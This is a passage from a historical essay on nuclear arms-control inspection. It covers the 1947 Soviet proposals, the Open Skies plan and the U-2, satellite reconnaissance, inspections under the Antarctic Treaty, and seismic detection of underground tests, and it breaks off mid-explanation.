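| Presence of foreign staff | Continuous at the agency's own plants | Periodic visits |
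| Search for hidden plants | Surveys on the ground and from the air; searches, some of which need a warrant | Special investigations on suspicion |
| Research on atomic explosives | Open to the agency | Closed to the Control Commission |
| American bombs | Eliminated at a later stage, still undecided | Banned before the inspection agreement is concluded |

The day after Gromyko spoke, Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris that the Soviet offer was "a new concession" and the first that deserved to be called a plan. He thought the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty.

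The main obstacle was whether the weapons ban or inspection would come first. The Soviet delegate insisted that the convention banning atomic weapons be in force before governments concluded a convention establishing inspections. That order would have required the United States to disarm before any inspectors entered the Soviet Union.

The Soviet proposal was also weak on finding hidden plants. The majority complained that the Soviet position "virtually ignored" secret facilities, which was a little unfair, since the text allowed special investigations. But an investigation required grounds for suspicion, and inspectors who visited only declared mines and plants would have had little chance of finding any. The majority plan would have sent surveyors and aircraft to search for undeclared sites.

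The commission discussed the Soviet proposals at only a few meetings and never treated them as a basis for negotiation. On 5 April 1948 it rejected them by nine votes to two. The majority had endorsed a joint statement, which Goldschmidt helped to write, by experts from Canada, China, France and Britain. The experts argued that the Soviet scheme would not prevent governments from diverting material, could not detect secret work and had no means of prompt enforcement. They also called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that nobody else could make them.

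Nearly forty years later, Goldschmidt thought that he and his colleagues might have made a mistake in rejecting the Soviet proposals. He described the rejection as a case of "the better being the enemy of the good". The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on much the same kind of inspection as those proposals. Countries without nuclear weapons keep their own plants, promise not to make bombs, and accept visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency. By February 1986, 127 such countries had joined, accepting an arrangement that the experts had called completely unrealistic. The Soviet proposals also covered uranium mines, which the later system exempted at the request of some Western producers.

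The 1947 proposals resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty in their methods of inspection, but their purpose was very different. The treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, whereas the proposals would have applied to every state, including two rivals that each feared a few hidden bombs could decide a war. A weakness in inspection that Belgium or Mexico could accept in 1968 might have been intolerable to the United States in 1947. The experts' worry about secret plants also proved justified. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret enrichment programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its declared sites.

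Goldschmidt thought serious talks might at best have produced an early non-proliferation treaty between two countries with a small number of bombs each, before either had a hydrogen bomb. He did not claim that either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948. He also allowed that Soviet leaders may have offered inspection because they were sure the West would refuse it as long as prohibition had to come first.

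### The Security Council vote of June 1948

The commission reported in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse, and the matter returned to the Security Council. On 22 June the Council voted nine to two for an American resolution approving the commission's three reports. The Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it, and this time the Soviet vote was a veto, so the resolution failed.

*The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948), the State Department's instructions to its delegation, asked for the debate to finish before July, when Ukraine and then the Soviet Union would take the chair. One purpose of the debate was to draw the world's attention to the Soviet refusal. If the Soviet Union vetoed the first resolution, a friendly member was to introduce a second that merely sent the reports to the General Assembly. In the "unlikely event" that the Soviet Union voted yes,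 the delegation was to seek an adjournment and wait for new instructions.

Canada introduced the second resolution. Gromyko argued that it was substantive rather than procedural, which would have allowed him to veto it too, but he said he would not hold up the Council. It passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining. That autumn the General Assembly approved the majority plan in a non-binding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions.

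The Soviet veto came almost eighteen months after the vote people often confuse it with, and it blocked an endorsement of three reports. Without the veto, governments would still have had to write a treaty, which the Soviet Union could have refused to sign.

### Whether Moscow wanted an agreement

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, discusses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that show how the Soviet position on inspection changed at the end of 1946. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. Skobeltsyn complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Just over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist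 that strict international control was necessary.

In a speech to the General Assembly on 29 October, Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly and warned that the other side might answer with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else". He called for a ban on atomic weapons but said nothing about international control, and the Americans attacked him for this omission. On 7 November he asked Stalin for permission to add a point proposing permanent control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspection of general arms reductions should be separate, because it would be temporary, while atomic inspection would be permanent.

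The cables suggest that the Soviet Union added inspection to its position mainly to answer criticism. Skobeltsyn and Molotov both raised it because the Soviet case looked bad without it. In Holloway's account, neither man discussed what inspectors might find in the Soviet Union or how many of them the country could tolerate. But the cables do not show Stalin ordering his diplomats to prevent an agreement.

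Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov paid careful attention to the talks, but this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and in the meantime he wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. It therefore made sense for him to criticise the American plan while offering a coherent alternative. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would have gone ahead with a Soviet bomb whatever happened at the UN. He added that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up the American bombs.

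In October 1946, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the US Department of Energy. Lindsay concluded that the Russians would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. This account comes from one private conversation that an American recorded, but it is consistent with the pace of the Soviet nuclear programme.

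Stalin would probably have rejected any agreement that stopped him from building a bomb while the United States still had some. It is less clear what he would have done if the United States had offered to give up its bombs by a fixed date. The Soviet proposals of 1947 carried little risk for him, because inspectors would come only by invitation and only after the United States had disarmed, which he had no reason to expect. If Washington had accepted the proposals, he would have had to open the reactor that had started up in December 1946 to inspectors or publicly withdraw the offer.

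American officials were hardly more flexible. They disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the order of steps. Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, and that by mid-1946 the administration had already given up whatever hope it had.

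## Open Skies and the objection that inspection is espionage

On 10 May 1955, in the UN disarmament subcommittee in London, the Soviet Union proposed a way to guard against surprise attack. It had accepted that inspectors might miss secret bomb-making, and they might also miss hidden stocks of bomb material, so it proposed watching for preparations for war, which were harder to hide than a bomb. Foreign observers at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields would raise the alarm if a country began massing its forces. Their control posts would have no seismographs, unlike those that both sides later discussed for a test ban. President Eisenhower thought the scheme would need too many inspectors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) pointed out a more serious weakness, which was that bombers or missiles could strike before the troops mobilised.

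### What Eisenhower offered

Eisenhower made a rival proposal on 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a "complete blueprint" of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. The plan became known as Open Skies.

The American delegation gave the UN subcommittee the details in August (Boulden, *Open Skies*, 1990). The blueprints would list every military plant and installation, and the strength, command structure and location of all major forces. Both sides would hand over the same kind of information at the same time, and each could check the other's on the spot. Each would fly its own aircraft, as often as it liked, with a representative of the host country on board. The Americans also adopted the Soviet idea of ground observers.

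Open Skies did not limit any weapons, so it provided monitoring with almost nothing to verify. If a Soviet blueprint had listed twenty bombers at an airfield and a photograph had shown forty, the Americans would have learned that the list was false, but the Soviet Union would not have broken any limit on bombers.

Eisenhower answered that the information was valuable in itself. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that no government would start a nuclear war unless it was sure of escaping retaliation, and that it could not have that certainty if the other side saw the attack coming. This was a reasonable argument about bombers, which need large airfields. But analysts would have had to take the photographs home and study them, so any warning would have been slow.

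### The Soviet reply

At a buffet after the meeting, Eisenhower explained the plan to Nikita Khrushchev while Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, took notes. Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said politely that the flights would only let the two countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had, and would leave armaments as they were or even allow them to grow.

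Eisenhower then told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war Zhukov would surely have paid many roubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. But aerial photographs could help a country plan an attack as well as warn it of one, and neither side could control how the other would use them.

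Many accounts quote Khrushchev as calling the plan a "bald espionage plot". That phrase comes from Eisenhower's memoirs, published eight years later, and Bohlen's note is milder. A week after the buffet, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda. Dulles's cable home, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, supports Bohlen on both points, recording that the Soviet leaders called the plan an extension of existing intelligence work and no substitute for disarmament.

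The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, gave a different reason in early August. He told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that aerial photography would achieve little because both countries were so large that one could "conceal anything" in them. This objection is compatible with Khrushchev's complaint about spying, because aerial photographs could reveal an airfield or a factory but miss a bomb in a shed. The Americans would then have a list of targets without knowing how many bombs the Soviet Union had.

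The Federation of American Scientists' *Sparring on Arms* (1955) reported that Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower on 19 September that "in principle, we have no objections". But Bulganin objected that the plan left out forces and bases in other countries, where the United States had far more than the Soviet Union. In October the Americans offered to include overseas bases, and Eisenhower offered to accept the control posts the Soviet Union had proposed, together with the flights.

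In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, agreed to consider aerial photography, but only in the final stage of an agreement that reduced armaments and banned atomic weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine treated this as a refusal because the final stage would never come, since both governments had admitted that nobody could enforce such a ban. In a letter of February 1956 Bulganin dropped the word "final", and in March the Soviet delegation offered to consider flights at an unspecified stage, once confidence had grown. By that summer, Andrei Gromyko was calling the flights "notorious".

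On 16 December 1955 the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7, with no abstentions, for a resolution that gave priority to Open Skies. Only the Soviet bloc opposed it. The vote overstates support for Open Skies, because the resolution also gave priority to the Soviet proposal for control posts and called for whatever disarmament could already be carried out with safeguards. Britain and France wanted cuts in weapons and disliked having to defend what Soviet diplomats called "control without disarmament".

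### Whether Washington expected acceptance

The idea came from a panel of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, gathered at the Quantico marine base in June 1955. In Boulden's account, the panel believed that the American military lead would shrink over the next five years, and it wanted a proposal to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. If Moscow failed the test, the United States could justify spending heavily to keep its lead. The panel recommended inspection without arms limits, at least until both sides had learned what inspection could do.

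Some of the preparation looks like planning for a propaganda victory. On 12 July, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), Rockefeller left Dulles a booklet for the president called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles questioned whether the president should be getting such advice from outside his department. He came to support Open Skies on the evening before the speech because it offered "drama and substance" at no risk to the United States. The British and French had no warning of it.

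The private discussion afterwards suggests otherwise. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower recalls that Khrushchev complained in Geneva about people who make proposals only to have them refused. Eisenhower says he looked him in the eye and replied, "Take me up on my proposal." Dulles urged his colleagues not to follow up the plan as a propaganda stunt, and officials were already drafting the details. But he also suggested waiting at least a month before criticising the Soviet Union for not accepting, so he was not counting on a quick agreement.

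American officials probably expected the Soviets to refuse but would have honoured an acceptance, because the United States had little to lose. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, anyone could photograph 99 per cent of American territory from a hired private plane, and Soviet agents had surely done so, whereas American photographs of the Soviet interior were patchy.

The United States was less ready to accept limits on its forces. In 1952 it had proposed a ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million men each for itself, the Soviet Union and China, confident that Moscow would refuse. When the Soviet government accepted 1.5 million in May 1955, American officials realised that they would have to abandon their overseas bases or drastically reduce the forces there, and they withdrew the offer. Khrushchev therefore had some grounds for suspecting that inspection would not lead to disarmament.

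### The trade-off between transparency and security

Political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the general problem behind this dispute. One state might arm in secret, and another wants to know whether it is doing so. Let τ be the chance that the watching state detects secret arming in a given period, say a year. Giving inspectors more access raises τ. An agreement that relies on inspection has to meet two conditions:

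τ ≥ τₘᵢₙ (transparency)

τ ≤ τₘₐₓ (security)

Below τₘᵢₙ, the inspected state is too likely to get away with cheating. Above τₘₐₓ, the watching state learns so much that it would gain more from using that knowledge to attack or to build weapons of its own than from keeping the agreement. If τₘᵢₙ is greater than τₘₐₓ, no level of access works. Suppose the watching state needs a 60 per cent chance of catching a secret bomber programme, but any access that gives it more than a 40 per cent chance would also show it how to destroy the existing bombers on the ground. The two governments then cannot reach a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

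The lower limit comes from the temptation to cheat. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, the inspected state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in that period, and k is the cost of the effort. G is what the state gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, and so the most a cheat can lose. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, because the other side finds out when the weapon appears, or with probability τ if the effort has not yet succeeded. The right-hand side is the expected gain. τₘᵢₙ is higher for a weapon that a state can build quickly or that would change the balance of power.

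The upper limit comes from the watching state's own temptation:

W(τ) + R ≤ T

W(τ) is what the watching state could expect from a war or an arms race using what the inspectors had learned, and it rises with the inspectors' access, τ. R is what the inspected state could expect if it expelled the inspectors and armed openly. T is the total the two states can divide. If W(τ) and R add up to more than T, no division can satisfy both states. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, W would not rise with τ and a deal would always be possible.

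They expect the trade-off to be worst for closed states, as the Soviet Union was in 1955. Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei recalls in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* that Western leaders took the refusal of Open Skies as a sign that Moscow was hiding something dangerous, but the secret was "that they had nothing to hide". His father feared that the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Eisenhower had given Khrushchev a brochure of aerial photographs, the last of which showed a man reading a newspaper in his courtyard. The quality of the pictures convinced Khrushchev that he must keep American planes out.

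This is a son's memory, written down decades later, but it matches a result in Coe and Vaynman's appendix. In their model, a state without an agreement keeps inspectors out to protect its position in a conflict, even when everyone knows that it is arming, so a refusal is poor evidence of a hidden programme. A 1951 CIA report had noted the same danger for the United States, since more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets.

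Open Skies is an imperfect test of the model, however, because it set no arms limit that either side could violate. The Soviet Union would have accepted full exposure without any American restraint in return, gaining only some reassurance against surprise attack and photographs of a country it could already study. Its refusal does not show that it would have rejected the same flights as part of real disarmament. The model also assumes that both sides would gain from a limit if they could verify it, and the American retreat from the 1.5 million ceiling gives some reason to doubt that. Still, the fear of espionage was real, and it returned when the two sides argued over test ban inspectors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the model's trade-off to monitoring AI.

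### The U-2

After failing to get Soviet permission for overflights, the United States made them anyway. The Central Intelligence Agency's U-2 spy plane flew at about 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters and missiles. Secrecy hid Soviet weakness but also encouraged the flights, because Khrushchev's boasts about his long-range missiles gave Washington another reason to look.

The first flight passed over Moscow and Leningrad on 4 July 1956, the day Khrushchev toasted Eisenhower at the American embassy. Soviet radar tracked the plane. The Soviet government sent a protest note but mostly kept quiet afterwards, because a public complaint would have meant admitting that it could not shoot the planes down. Sergei Khrushchev writes that his father did not mention the flights when he visited Eisenhower in 1959 because he did not want to give the Americans the satisfaction of hearing him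 beg.

On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan to photograph missile and nuclear sites on his way to Norway. Sergei Khrushchev counted it as the twenty-fourth U-2 mission over Soviet territory. A missile exploded just behind the plane near Sverdlovsk, and Powers parachuted to the ground. Soviet crews kept firing and killed one of their own pilots.

American officials said that a weather plane had strayed off course. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive. Soviet searchers had also recovered the camera. Four days later Eisenhower admitted that he had known about the flights. He argued that they were necessary because there was no Open Skies agreement, according to the State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*.

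The four leaders were due to meet in Paris that month to discuss issues including Berlin and a test ban. In his *Summit Conference Statement* (1960), Khrushchev demanded that the United States condemn the flights, renounce them and punish those responsible. He said governments flew such missions "with a view to starting war", and suggested postponing the summit for six to eight months. Eisenhower replied that he had already suspended the flights and would not resume them. He also planned to propose a United Nations system of aerial surveillance for any country willing to accept it. He refused to apologise, and the Soviet delegation went home.

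The U-2 gave the United States some of what Khrushchev had refused in 1955, but it was a poor basis for a treaty. Two dozen flights in four years could photograph only narrow strips of a huge country. Washington could not use the pictures to accuse Moscow of cheating without admitting how it had obtained them. The flights also gave Soviet diplomats a good example for their argument that inspection was a cover for spying.

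### Satellites

Satellites soon made the aircraft less necessary. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower chose to accept foreign satellites passing over the United States rather than try to stop them, as the Stimson Center recounts. The CIA's Discoverer satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, and the Soviet Union developed its own Zenit satellites. Both countries could have deployed weapons against the other's satellites but decided they gained more from watching each other. American Heritage concludes that they had accepted Open Skies without signing an agreement.

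Satellites provided no blueprints or observers on the ground, but they let each superpower see more of the other's arsenal without its consent. Once a state can see enough from outside, an agreement no longer needs inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on missiles and bombers in 1964 but did limit missiles in 1972, when satellites could reliably count the fixed silos.

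Satellites could not keep track of smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on medium-range missiles in the 1980s, the Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed only more limited checks. At a missile factory, for instance, a sensor at the gate would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

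## Why inspection was accepted in Antarctica

The Soviet Union accepted open inspection in Antarctica while it was still resisting it at home. On 1 December 1959 it signed the Antarctic Treaty with the United States and the ten other countries that had done research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide scientific programme. The treaty combined ideas that the two sides had proposed separately in 1955. It provided for declarations and aerial observation, as Eisenhower's Open Skies plan had, and for foreign observers on the ground, as the Soviet plan of that May had. Time called these arrangements a "wide-open, no-strings-attached inspection system".

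### What the treaty bans and what observers may see

Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but allows military personnel and equipment for research or other peaceful work. The United States needed this exception because its navy supplied its stations. Article V bans all nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste.

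Article V's ban on nuclear explosions is easier to verify than Article I's ban on military activity, because any nuclear explosion violates it, whatever its purpose. Under Article I, a soldier may drive a tractor for a survey team but not on manoeuvres, so an inspector who finds soldiers and tractors still has to judge what they are there for. The Acheson–Lilienthal board had drawn the same distinction when it proposed to forbid all national uranium mines, whatever their purpose.

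Article VII gives inspection rights to the consultative parties, meaning the twelve original signatories and any later member that does substantial research in Antarctica. Each may appoint its own citizens as observers, with "complete freedom of access" to the whole continent at any time. Observers may enter every station, examine its equipment, and board ships and aircraft at loading and unloading points. Any consultative party may also fly over any area. Governments must give advance notice of their expeditions, their stations and any military personnel or equipment they plan to bring.

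A government must announce its observers' names, but it needs no evidence of a violation or permission from a host, and it faces no yearly limit on visits. Under Article VIII, observers on duty answer only to their own country's courts, so Argentina could not prosecute a British observer for entering land that both countries claim.

### How the two clauses came into the text

The inspection clause caused little trouble. On 11 May 1959 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Mikhail Menshikov, discussed the open questions over lunch with Paul Daniels, the American special adviser on Antarctica. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) records that Menshikov foresaw no major difficulties over observers. Two weeks earlier, Daniels and a Soviet diplomat had agreed that they could probably drop a proposed limit on the number of observers.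 After two more meetings in the week of the lunch, Daniels concluded that the two sides still disagreed only on which other countries could join and how to settle disputes. At the Geneva test ban talks, by contrast, the two governments would argue for years over the number of inspections.

The formal conference opened in Washington in October. The State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* instructed the American delegation to accept a treaty only if it gave the United States an effective right to inspect all activities in Antarctica. The American conditions did not include a ban on nuclear explosions. Moore argues in *Particular generalisation* (2008) that the United States at first opposed such a ban because it hoped to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests there, and that the anti-nuclear movement helped get the ban into the treaty.

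Four days into the conference, according to the historian Ryan Musto, Argentina surprised the other delegations by proposing a ban on all nuclear explosions. By early November, Argentina and Australia were jointly offering a weaker text that allowed a country to set off a non-military nuclear explosion after giving notice and consulting the others. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, reported that the Soviet delegates wanted to delete this exception because they said it would undermine Article I and complicate inspection.

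This was a good argument, because a nuclear explosion set off to dig a harbour can also teach weapon designers something, and an inspector who arrived afterwards would have had to work out which purpose was the real one. But the Soviet delegates also said they could accept a treaty that left the subject out, so a total ban was not their condition for signing. Argentina, Chile and New Zealand preferred a total ban. The final Article V bans every explosion, but adds that if all the consultative parties later join a wider agreement on nuclear explosions, its rules will apply in Antarctica. Peaceful explosions could therefore be allowed later, but any consultative party could block them by staying out of the wider agreement.

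Both governments saw the treaty as a precedent, though probably for different things. Phleger told the US Senate that inspection in Antarctica would provide practical experience for future agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and disarmament. According to the State Department's *Report on the Second Consultative Meeting Under the Antarctic Treaty*, the Soviet ambassador praised the treaty as an "example" at a meeting of the parties in Buenos Aires in July 1962. The report adds that Soviet delegates had until then avoided mentioning the inspection provisions. The Soviets may have valued the treaty's bans and only tolerated inspection, but a diplomat's praise is weak evidence either way.

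### Which conditions mattered

The simplest explanation is that the stations held few secrets. In late 1961, the US Navy had to consider how to handle inspection where there were secrets, because its supply ships carried classified papers and an observer could board them while they unloaded. The navy had already limited the cipher equipment on board to items that a foreigner could safely see, and it asked the State Department what to do about the papers. In *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, Owen (1961) drafted an answer under which observers could examine a document only as far as necessary to establish that it was a document, and ships would carry as few classified documents as possible.

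When open inspection first threatened American secrets, officials proposed to remove some of them and restrict inspectors' access to the rest. Neither remedy would have worked for a missile factory, which a government cannot move before an inspection or conceal by restricting access to documents. Neither superpower would likely have accepted Article VII if its stations had contained anything of that kind. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, access to Antarctica revealed so little of military use that the upper limit on transparency hardly mattered.

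The continent's low military value made the bans easier to accept. Antarctica is far from both superpowers, and neither had bases there to give up. It still had some military value, since the United States had wanted to keep the option of nuclear tests there and, as the Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* recounts, feared that the Soviet Union might deploy nuclear weapons there. If Antarctica had been a good place for missiles, the two governments would probably have rejected Article I, and observers would have had little to verify. Low military value also meant that a weak inspection system was good enough, because a hidden cache of rifles at the South Pole would not have decided a war and inspectors did not need to find it within weeks.

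Many accounts cite the lack of recognised sovereignty as a reason inspection was accepted. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. Since the 1920s the United States had refused to recognise sovereignty over land that nobody could settle, a policy that Muntean traces to Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes. The Soviet Union recognised no claims either, and TIME's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported that Soviet bases stood on territory that Australia claimed. Americans could visit these bases without crossing a Soviet border, so strictly speaking such visits were not on-site inspections.

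The seven claimants regarded the land as theirs, yet they agreed to let foreign observers in without permission. Article IV made this easier by freezing the legal position. Signing the treaty did not give up a claim or recognise anyone else's, and nothing a country did while the treaty was in force could strengthen or weaken a claim. Careful drafting could therefore get around the obstacle of sovereignty. The Soviet Union had also offered some inspection of its own territory, in 1947 and 1957. It would probably have refused inspection under Article VII's terms on an empty island off Siberia, but it might have been worried about what observers could see from the island rather than about letting them cross its border. Antarctica had neither recognised borders nor important secrets, so the case cannot show which of these absences made inspection acceptable.

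Every consultative party has the same inspection rights, but this only partly explains why the Soviet Union accepted inspection in Antarctica. Open Skies also offered both sides equal rights, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Equal rules exposed far more in the Soviet Union than in the United States, whereas in Antarctica both countries ran similar research stations. The Soviet Union would surely have refused a clause that allowed only Americans to inspect, but it seems to have had little interest in inspecting anyone itself and appears never to have used the right in Soviet times.

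The demand for national observers instead of an international inspectorate came mainly from the United States. In *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, William Muntean traces it to American difficulties with multinational inspection during the Korean War. The Soviet government usually called Americans who looked around its installations spies, and its own 1947 plan had provided for an international staff. It therefore probably accepted national observers in spite of their nationality.

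An international body might have caused more trouble with other countries. American officials had earlier considered a joint administration for the continent, but their military chiefs did not want the Soviet Union in it, and Secretary of State Dulles expected Chile and Argentina to object. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* points out that the treaty has never had an administrative body to oversee its implementation. The historian Peter Beck notes that some commentators considered this failure to internationalise the region a lost opportunity.

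The treaty banned weapons that no country had yet put in Antarctica, which was probably as important as the lack of secrets. No country had to disarm before its rival, so the dispute over whether disarmament or inspection should come first never arose. Nor did inspectors have to work out how many weapons remained after disarmament, a problem McCloy later explained to Khrushchev. Antarctica started with none of the banned weapons and the treaty allowed none, so a single missile would have been a violation.

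### How inspection has worked

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole. The United States followed in January 1964 with two teams, which visited the stations of six countries, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the teams to remember that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative.

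The Press' *U.S. Observers Visit Mirny* (1964), a New Zealand newspaper report, describes how the team inspecting Soviet stations flew 706 miles from McMurdo to Vostok as passengers on an American supply flight. The supply flights were delivering a construction crew and parts for a 130-foot antenna, which the Americans were to build at Vostok for a joint study of cosmic rays. The observers spent the night there and later went on to Mirny, the main Soviet base. Their country was already working with the people they were inspecting, which would not have been true at a Soviet missile site.

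By December 1966 Argentina, Australia and Britain had also inspected American stations. *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica* (The Press, 1966) reported that, according to American officials, inspectors had found no irregularities and nobody expected any. American observers returned to Soviet stations that season.

CSIS reported in 2024 that the treaty's secretariat had counted 60 inspections since 1961, the latest in February 2020. That is about one a year for the whole continent. The United States had conducted 17 and Britain only eight, but Britain's covered 138 sites, more than any other country's. Twelve countries carried out inspections in the first three decades, and 22 did so in the next three. Countries with territorial claims mostly inspect the areas they claim, partly because they have ships and aircraft nearby. Russia took part in two joint inspections with the United States in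 2012, and China has conducted two of its own.

Since a 1991 agreement on the Antarctic environment, inspectors have also looked at matters such as pollution. Joint inspections save money. In 2005 a team from Britain, Peru and Australia visited 14 working stations, eight closed ones, five historic sites and a Russian tourist ship, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*.

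Muntean led the American inspection of February 2020, which covered an Italian station, a South Korean station and one that China was building on Inexpressible Island. The team gave the first station about 36 hours' notice, as a courtesy and to reduce the risk of an accident, and did not tell New Zealand, which claims the area. The inspectors saw every part of each station and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. Military personnel were working at the Italian and South Korean stations, as Article I allows. The inspectors were mainly concerned that an emergency at one of the stations might draw on American resources at McMurdo. They also urged China to complete its environmental paperwork, which China did the following year.

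These results are encouraging but give little indication of how well the system would catch a determined cheat. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) acknowledges that many sites rarely receive inspectors and that some never have, mostly because travel is difficult and expensive. Station staff usually know in advance that a team is coming. Inspectors also have trouble assessing equipment that has both civilian and military uses. A satellite ground station can help a research ship find its position and can also support military navigation, and an observer cannot easily tell from the antenna which it is doing.

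Governments have been less reliable about advance notice. CSIS reports that by 2023 only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed their annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, and almost no country supplies the required information about military personnel and equipment. The treaty has survived these lapses, which suggests that its members do not yet see a missing report as a sign of danger.

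### Why the precedent did not reach home territory

In late 1959 an American newspaper editorial, which the Wilson Center quotes, proposed a similar arrangement for the Arctic, saying it would make it "considerably more difficult" for Russia and the United States to fire intercontinental missiles at each other. That effect also made both governments unlikely to agree. The Arctic lies on the shortest route between the two countries, and both had radar stations and bomber bases there that they would have had to dismantle or open to inspection.

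Almost none of the conditions that had made inspection easy in Antarctica existed on Soviet or American home territory. Both countries already had nuclear weapons at home, and neither was prepared to give them all up first. An observer free to go anywhere at any time could have learned where the missiles were and, in the Soviet case, how few there were. On the American side, the navy had worried about observers reading papers on a supply ship, and would hardly have let a Soviet team move freely around a submarine base.

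A test ban would have required much less access than this, since inspectors would have needed to visit only the sites of suspicious tremors. But those sites could have been near military installations, and Soviet leaders could not tell from experience in Antarctica whether an inspector looking for signs of an explosion would ignore everything else.

Press and McGee write that the Antarctic precedent paved the way for inspection in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the missile treaty of 1987 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The link to the Outer Space Treaty is plausible, because the Moon also had no recognised owner and no existing weapons. The missile treaty is a much weaker example. It came 28 years after the Antarctic Treaty. It also applied to factories and bases that held many secrets, and its negotiators had to specify in detail what the inspectors could see.

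## Telling underground tests from earthquakes

The number of sites inspectors would have to visit under a test ban depended on how many tremors seismologists could not explain, and estimates varied widely. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs expected 20 to 100 a year worldwide, counting only those at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Early in 1959, an American seismologist put the figure at 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the number in those two countries was about zero.

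### Detection and identification

The fastest wave from an earthquake or an underground explosion is the P-wave, which travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. A distant seismograph records it as a small wiggle. The instrument also picks up background noise from wind, surf and traffic, which hides any wave that is not clearly stronger.

Seismologists can reduce the noise by spreading an array of instruments over several kilometres and combining their records. The P-wave reaches the instruments in a predictable order, so the analyst can align the records and add them together, while much of the noise cancels out. As Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the gain in sensitivity is at best the square root of the number of instruments, and somewhat less in practice. An array of 16 is therefore at most four times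 as sensitive as a single instrument.

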